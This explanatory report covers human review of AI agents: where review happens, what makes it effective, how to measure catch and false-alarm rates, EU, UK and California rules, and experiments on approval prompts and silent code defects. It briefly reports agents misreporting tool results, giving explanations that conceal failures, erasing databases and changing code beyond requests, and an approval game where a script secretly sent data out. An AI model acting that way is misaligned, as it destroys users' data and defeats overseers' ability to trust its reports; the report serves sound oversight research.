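# Human review of AI agent decisions: what reviewers can catch, and how to document, design, train for and test it

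## What a reviewer of AI agents does, and how to measure it

In human review of AI agent decisions, a person called the reviewer approves, corrects, stops or checks what an AI agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It may search a database, run commands on a computer, send a message or make a payment. Companies and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers and process claims, and many of these organizations rely on reviewers to keep the agents' mistakes from doing harm.

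The running example is an invented retailer. A customer writes that a jacket arrived torn. The retailer's AI refund agent reads the message, finds the order, looks up the returns policy, works out the amount and proposes a refund. An employee then approves or rejects the refund, and the retailer pays it only if the employee approves.

### From one prediction to a chain of actions

Reviewers of older AI systems mostly had one output to judge. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes that job as deciding whether a prediction or a risk score is correct. An agent instead produces a long string of intermediate steps, faster than a person can read them, and an early mistake changes the meaning of everything after it.

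Suppose the customer with the torn jacket had bought two jackets, and the agent opens the wrong order. It then applies the correct policy to the wrong purchase, calculates the sum correctly and drafts a polite reply. Every step after the lookup is sound, but the refund is still wrong. A reviewer who rechecks the sum won't find the mistake, because it is in the order number. Mitchell and colleagues describe a common cause of such chains of error, which they call tool hallucination. The agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong settings, or misreports what a tool returned, and the error then affects the rest of the plan.

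Timing also matters more. A risk score has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent's action takes effect as soon as the agent performs it, and some effects are permanent. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files, unauthorised payments and private data made public. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that erased databases. The retailer can perhaps recover an overpayment, with some loss of goodwill, but it cannot take back a customer's home address once the agent has emailed it to a stranger.

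The reviewer works from an action trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, often with its stated reasons. A trace can mix log entries that software writes when a tool runs with text that the agent generates about what it is doing and why. The agent's text is weaker evidence because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions or file reports that conceal a failure. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that about 10% of explanations were wrong and that the agent sounded confident anyway, though this is one person's impression of one set of tools. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing summaries with raw logs as a form of audit. For example, if the agent's summary mentions a photograph of the torn jacket, the log should contain an entry for opening that photograph.

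### The four review points

A review point is a moment when a person looks at an agent's work. There are four: when the agent has a plan, before it takes a particular action, when it has finished, and later, when the person looks at a sample of its work.

A reviewer who checks the plan before the agent acts can still prevent an entire wrong approach. If the retailer recalls a batch of jackets and the agent plans to refund everyone who bought one in March, a reviewer who knows that the faulty batch shipped in April can prevent hundreds of wrong payments with one correction. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 (12 of them from a single company), found that developers put a good deal of work into drafting plans with their agents, because changing a design takes less work than changing finished code. But a plan only describes what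 the agent intends to do. An agent with a correct plan for the torn jacket could still open the wrong order. Several of the developers later treated the plan as proof of what the agent had actually done, and skipped the closer check.

To review a single action before it happens, people usually use an approval prompt, which holds up the action until someone says yes or no. This is the last chance to prevent an irreversible step, and the refund employee works at this point. The reviewer cannot undo earlier steps, and correcting the course of the work may also be hard. One of the 17 interviewed developers had found that an agent does not get back on track when someone redirects it midway, and would instead stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Most of the 17 rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the developers handed over small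 tasks that finished quickly, which makes the finding a poor guide to agents that run for hours.

Reviewing the finished result prevents people from using bad work, but it does not prevent or undo side effects that occurred along the way. This form of review suits software well, since an agent's draft code affects nobody until a person merges it, and it was the form that the developers talked about most. However, when a developer asked for a fix, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer felt obliged to read everything again.

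Reviewing a sample of decisions after they take effect is too late to help the cases in the sample, unless the organisation can reverse or compensate for them, but it can improve later decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which halts or changes single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at data from days or weeks and then retrain the system or redesign the task. Some faults are visible only across many cases. If the refund agent pays customers who write in Spanish slightly less than other customers, a reviewer who looks at refunds one at a time has no way to notice.

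Settings that limit the agent in advance, such as a list of files it may never delete, are not a fifth review point, because nobody judges an action when such a setting takes effect. Dhanorkar and colleagues do, reasonably, count them as oversight work.

### What makes review effective

A person can be placed at any of these points and still change nothing. The law has its own tests of whether human involvement is meaningful. For a general account, the most useful starting point is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. The paper holds that oversight exists to reduce risk, so a reviewer is effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

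*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes real failures of each condition. It is a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The cases below follow its account.

**Power to change the outcome.** In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Reviewers may also be discouraged or forbidden from using an option that does work. Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support.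 Its advisers had formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

**Access to the relevant facts.** Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down without warning. Pilots had little insight into MCAS and inadequate training, and in an emergency they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Gaube and colleagues divide access to the facts into three parts. The information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. This division helps in tracing a failure, because each part needs a different repair.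 At the retailer, the photograph of the jacket might be missing from the screen, it might be three clicks away, or the reviewer might open it and mistake torn packaging for a torn jacket.

**Self-control** means that the reviewer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that the distraction had impaired her ability to react, and they also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver engaged. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar design problem in overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Because the job causes the inattention, it would be a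 mistake to blame the person.

The reviewer must have **fitting intentions**, which means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other people involved. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, but their oversight makes things worse. A more ordinary example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that rewarded volume. Robodebt is the only one of these cases that the EDPS itself explicitly links to a listed condition, though the others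 fit on their facts. A refund reviewer with a quota of cases to close is in the same position as the Robodebt staff. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying raises the chance of fitting intentions, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with a conflicting interest.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they regard it as knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions largely cover. They also argue that a person needs power, knowledge and self-control to be morally responsible for something. An organisation that withholds the facts, or the authority to say no, therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer for an error that gets through.

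The account's weakness is its vagueness about amounts. Its definitions rely on words like "sufficient" and "fitting" without specifying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept this because effectiveness comes in degrees and different settings need different levels of it. The four conditions therefore help explain why a review fails, but they are a poor test of whether it does. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the resulting choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A manager could correctly find that the refund reviewer meets all four conditions and still not know whether that person stops 3 or 19 of every 20 wrong refunds.

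### Three rates

Counting settles it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence of a problem until there is enough to warrant stepping in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. It yields two measures of the reviewer, and a third number describes the agent:

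- The error rate is the share of the agent's actions reaching review that are wrong.
- The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that the reviewer stops.

Say the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and 20 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2%. The reviewer has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. One day then looks like this:

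| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct refunds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Review reduces the share of wrong refunds among those that go out from 2% to about 0.6%, or 6 in 937. It also makes 49 customers a day wait for money they are owed. Only 14 of the 63 rejections, or 22%, are real errors, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 980 correct refunds, while the 70% catch rate applies to only 20 wrong ones.

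In general, if the agent's error rate is *e* and the reviewer's hit rate is *h* and false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of rejections that are real errors is *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*). This share therefore depends on the agent as much as on the reviewer. If the retailer improves the agent until only 2 refunds in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer, with unchanged hit and false-alarm rates, will stop about 50 correct refunds a day and between one and two wrong ones, so fewer than 3% of the rejections will be justified.

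Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. The reviewer in the table decides 945 out of 1,000 refunds correctly, fewer than the 980 that someone would get right by approving everything without reading.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate also have to appear together, because a reviewer can raise the first simply by rejecting more. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity (d′), which is how well the reviewer tells wrong decisions from correct ones, from the criterion, which is how much suspicion it takes to trigger a rejection. Sensitivity is z(*h*) − z(*f*), where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. For the refund reviewer it is about 2.2. Suppose a manager demands more caution and the reviewer raises the hit rate to 90% with no gain in sensitivity. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the false-alarm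 rate rises to almost 19%, so each day the reviewer catches 4 more wrong refunds and holds up about 135 more correct ones. Pressure alone only moves the criterion, but better information or training could raise the hit rate without adding false alarms.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models were the overseers, uses the same two definitions and adds a stricter one. A generally suspicious overseer will reject some wrong items by accident, so the experiment also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer correctly names the rule the item broke. This measure also applies to people. If the refund reviewer rejects the torn-jacket refund because the amount seems high, when the fault is the order number, the rejection is a hit but not a right-reason hit, and the agent may resubmit a smaller refund on the same wrong order.

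All three rates depend on knowing which refunds were wrong, and ordinary records do not show this. The retailer can investigate its 63 rejections and learn that 14 were justified. But the 6 wrong refunds that went through look just like the 931 correct ones, and a customer who received too much has little reason to complain.

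## What the law requires of human reviewers

The main rules on human review in the EU, the UK and California specify what reviewers must know and be able to change, when the review must happen and, in places, what the organisation must record. They do not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The EU's AI Act requires companies to arrange human oversight of certain AI systems. Data protection law mostly attaches extra duties to decisions that a machine takes alone, so a company that wants to avoid those duties has to show that a person really took part.

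Most of these rules cover decisions with serious consequences for someone's life, such as whether they get a job or a home, so they will rarely apply to a refund for one item of clothing, like the torn jacket. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that screens job applications for its shops. The agent reads each CV, scores the applicant and proposes whom to reject, and an employee confirms the rejections. Depending on where the applicants live, any of the laws below could apply to that employee's work.

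### The EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The duties fall on providers and deployers, as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A retailer that buys a hiring agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a retailer also becomes the provider if it takes a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk and uses it for hiring.

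**Article 14** mainly binds the provider. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Some the provider builds into the system, and others it identifies for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

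- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar

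The last item, stopping the system in a safe state, is harder for an agent than for a scoring tool. If someone stops the hiring agent halfway through sending 200 rejection emails, 100 applicants have a rejection and 100 have nothing, which is not obviously a safe state. A provider would have to decide in advance what the agent should finish, undo or report when it is stopped.

Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, this list covers power and access to the facts quite well. It covers self-control only as awareness of automation bias and doesn't mention the reviewer's intentions, so a quota that rewards fast approvals would not clearly breach Article 14. A provider might satisfy the awareness duty with an on-screen warning, even if it doesn't change what anyone approves. Laux and Ruschemeier object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides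 responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers neglects causes in the design and the workplace.

The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

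**Article 13** requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider measured in testing, known circumstances that create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Where appropriate, they must also cover how the system performs for particular groups of people. The hiring reviewer's employer should therefore be able to use the provider's test results to make a first guess at the agent's error rate. Article 13 does not require the provider to report how often people caught those errors.

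**Article 26**(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs show what the system did, so a deployer could keep all of them and still have no record of what the reviewer looked at.

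According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that the hiring reviewer has the job, but not that anyone trained them or that they could overrule the agent without trouble from their manager.

**Article 4**, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general, so it is the one provision here that plainly covers the refund reviewer too. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed it. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)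 calls this an obligation of means, as opposed to a purely voluntary one. Employers must still take measures, but if a reviewer learns little from the training, that alone no longer suggests a breach. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires their reviewers to have the necessary competence.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission had wanted to link their start to the readiness of supporting measures, but the final law sets fixed dates. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the hiring agent, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Articles 13 and 14 follow the same new timetable. Article 4 has applied since February 2025.

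### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to offer human review of some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

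Article 22 therefore does not apply if a person takes a real part before the decision is made. When it does apply, a person who reconsiders the decision at the applicant's request is a safeguard. The article does not specify how much involvement is enough to keep a decision outside it. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said in its 2018 guidelines that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

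The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for an applicant whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender had not calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain it.

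The court therefore looked at how much weight the score carried in practice, and the presence of a person at the end of the process did not settle the matter. If a software company scores the retailer's applicants and the employee almost always follows the score, the software company may legally be the one making the decision. The judgment gives no threshold for "strongly", so a company whose reviewer departs from the score in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether the law treats the score as the decision.

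### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires only that anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulations what does or does not count. Merely giving someone an opportunity to intervene is not enough, except in the intelligence services, where the same section treats a decision as "entirely automated" only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it.

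Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, which describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK employer may let the agent reject applicants without human review, though restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records, and to one particular legal ground for using data. The employer must then tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An employer whose reviewer only pretends to review is in the worst position, because it owes applicants these safeguards but has probably not set them up.

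The rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO published its reading of them as a draft on 31 March, and according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* the consultation closed on 29 May, with final guidance due in the summer and a statutory code, which courts must take into account, not expected to take effect before 2027. The chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), by the ICO, has the most detailed criteria in any of these regimes. (ADM is automated decision-making.) The person involved should:

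- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria to every decision about an individual. Spot checks are insufficient, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect, and designing the system does not count as involvement.

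For agents, this rules out some of the four review points. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards cannot make them human decisions. Approving a plan probably does not meet the requirement either, although the ICO does not discuss it, because an employee who approves the hiring agent's plan to "reject everyone below 60 points" has not assessed any applicant. The remaining options are to review each action before the agent takes it, or to review the finished result while it can still be changed.

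The ICO also says organisations "should" record how the person was involved, a weaker word than the "must" it uses on timing. If an applicant later asks for human intervention, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for a review, normally within one month, by a trained person who has access to the original facts and considers anything the applicant adds. Organisations should track the outcomes of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

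In 2019, the ICO suggested a more direct way to assess reviewers. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the suggestion that risk reports flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition matters more, because agreement rates barely distinguish good reviewers from bad ones when the system is rarely wrong. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who never reads anything agrees 100% of the time.

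The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. On 8 October 2026 the regulator addressed agents specifically. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO is collecting evidence on agents until 20 November, so more specific guidance may follow.

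### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations apply to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), defined as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, and must review and analyse it together with other relevant information (definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). The reviewer must also have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*).

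The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. If the retailer's reviewer meets all three elements, the hiring agent is not ADMT, and the retailer does not have to notify applicants beforehand or let them opt out. The retailer therefore has a strong reason to claim that its reviewer qualifies, but the definition does not require it to keep a record that would support the claim.

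### The four regimes compared

| | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Capacities and limits of the system, automation bias, how to interpret output; competence and training | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | While the system is in use | System logs for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence and all relevant data (2018 guidelines) | Power to change the decision (2018 guidelines) | Before the decision, or afterwards on request as a safeguard | Degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment (2018 guidelines) |
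| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft guidance | System's logic, outputs, limits and risks; data behind the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Before each decision applies | How the person was involved |
| California's ADMT rules | How to interpret and use the output; other relevant information | Make or change the decision | Before the decision | None in the definition |

The time column shows when the review happens. None of the four regimes sets a minimum time per case. One can argue that nobody "analyses" a CV in ten seconds, or that the "necessary support" in the AI Act includes a manageable workload, but an employer could dispute either point.

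### Green's objection, and proof as the reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that rules like these can do harm. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can tell a system's good outputs from its bad ones. Green concluded from experimental research that people mostly cannot do this reliably: they follow wrong advice, and when they depart from a system's advice, they often make the decision worse.

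Second, he argues that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it can be worse than no rule, because it makes a flawed system look legitimate without making it safer. An agency can buy such a system and answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks it. When the system then harms someone, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which is a generalisation. How many errors people catch varies with the task and with what they can see, and Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores and similar predictions, not from agents. A defender of oversight rules can reply that the law need not be based on any assumption about human ability. It can require each organisation to prove that its own reviewers catch errors, and withhold permission if they do not.

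Green gives much of this reply himself. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. The first demand goes beyond testing, and he is right to insist on it. If the retailer told its hiring agent to reject anyone with a two-year gap in their CV, parents returning to work would lose out even if a reviewer applied the rule with a perfect hit rate.

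Small organisations may also have too few cases to prove that their reviewers catch errors. If a shop receives 300 applications a year and its agent is wrong on 2% of them, its reviewers will see about six wrong proposals. That is far too few to estimate a hit rate unless the shop adds test cases of its own.

None of the laws discussed in this section expressly requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate. Article 26 of the AI Act and California's definition concern whether the reviewer is the right person, with the right training and powers. Article 4 of the Act now makes clear that it does not require any particular result. Article 13 requires performance figures, but only for the AI system. The ICO's draft also calls for evidence that a review took place, and *SCHUFA* depends on evidence of how much weight a score carried, but a reviewer could satisfy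 both and still miss most errors.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 is the best basis for such a requirement, because it is hard to show that people can effectively oversee a system without checking whether they notice its mistakes. Technical standards will determine much of what the word means in practice, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that those standards refer to the state of research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require a test with reviewers before a high-risk system goes on sale.

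## How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Few studies have put known mistakes into an agent's work and counted how many people caught. In those that did, people caught from about 14% to 66% of the mistakes. Most participants supervised coding agents, and none of the studies measured people whose regular job is to review one kind of case, as the retailer's refund employee does. The studies are more useful for finding where a check goes wrong than for predicting how many errors a particular reviewer will catch.

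### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code normally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default to a setting in which an automated classifier blocks risky commands and lets the others run. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human reviewers.

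Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

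The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human review did poorly here as a second line of defence, although someone who sees only a few prompts a day might do better than a tester who has to answer every prompt.

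The article announces a product that replaces human review, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low figure for people. Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about the security of agents, nevertheless finds the result believable. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) considers confirmation fatigue real and agrees that a classifier is the better solution. He also reproduces a chart whose caption calls the participants "paid developers", whereas the article's text calls them professional testers. The difference matters because someone who cannot read a command has little chance of recognising it as dangerous.

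The testers also had nothing to lose, because the project wasn't theirs. People protecting their own files would probably check more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than an ordinary mistake such as a wrong order number. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether one person in seven reliably catches such commands or everyone catches about one in seven. An employer could select the reliable people as reviewers in the first case, but would have to change the task in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the dangerous command's position at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between testers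 rather than fatigue.

The most serious gap is the lack of a false-alarm rate. A tester who refused 14% of all commands at random would score as well as the average tester. Anthropic's users reject only about 3% of prompts in ordinary use, which makes a 14% random refusal rate unlikely, but those users are different people doing different work.

A browser game produced a very different figure for a similar task. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs of the game, in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught 66% of the threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. The game had warned players to expect them.

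Players had a high catch rate, but they also blocked safe commands. They blocked 45% of the agent's commands to delete old build files, a routine step in programming. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

Players also missed some types of threat far more often than others. They missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, and 35% of commands that accessed files outside the job, such as stored passwords for cloud services. The command they missed most often, 65% of the time, ran a script with the harmless name "analyze", even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address. The game's author does not claim that it is an academic study, and results from anonymous players racing a clock are weak evidence of how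 professionals perform. The comparison between threats is more informative because they all appeared under the same conditions.

### Mistakes that look like finished work

A dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but many of an agent's mistakes are silent defects, errors that pass the standard checks and leave the output looking complete. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find them.

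Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code visibly failed a set of automatic checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the automatic checks before they could submit it, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

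One participant did not work on their last task, which left 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. To see where the others went wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues traced every task through the same series of stages:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 participants relied on the required tests |
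| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 checks stayed generic; 2 participants fixed the defect by working directly on the code |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 participants examined a different risk |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 participants overlooked the evidence |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 | 4 participants did not manage to fix it |

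The total of 28 includes two defects that participants fixed directly in the code. The largest group of failures was the 23 tasks in which people checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example they had received or asking the agent to "check" its own code. A manager who recorded only whether people had made an extra check would have seen a reassuring rate of 92%.

The 39% is slightly too low for a reviewer who only approves or rejects. It leaves out four participants who recognised the defect but failed to repair it, and a refund employee does not have to repair anything. Counting every recognised defect, including the two that participants fixed directly, gives 32 of 71, or 45%.

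#### The billing task

One of the six tasks shows what a good check looks like. The agent had to write code that added up a gym member's charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges. The silent defect treated refunds like cancellations, so the code ignored them too. Suppose that a participant runs the code on two small cases, with invented amounts:

| Test case | Total from correct code | Total from defective code |
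|---|---|---|
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Both cases address a real requirement of the task, but only the refund case is a diagnostic check, meaning a check whose result depends on whether the suspected error is present. The cancellation case gives 40 either way, so it provides no evidence about refunds, though it might make a participant more confident.

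For the torn jacket, a diagnostic check for a wrong order is to compare the jacket in the customer's photograph with the jacket on the order, provided that the customer's two jackets look different. Adding up the refund again would not serve this purpose. To choose the comparison, the reviewer first has to consider that the order might be wrong.

Participants did best on the billing task, where 9 of 12 (75%) fixed the defect. Only 1 of the same 12 (8%) fixed the defect in a task about merging overlapping gym classes in the same room. That defect also merged classes when one started at the exact minute the other ended. The difference in catch rates had not appeared when Dissanayake and colleagues piloted the tasks.

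#### Confidence, skill and practice

Participants mostly did not know when they had missed the defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A reviewer's stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a solution is correct, at least for errors of this kind.

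Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy among 86 Python programmers. A language model wrote assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs, and the programmers judged whether each one was correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Because they judged single outputs rather than an agent's actions, the experiment is better evidence about reviewers' confidence than about how often they catch an agent's mistakes.

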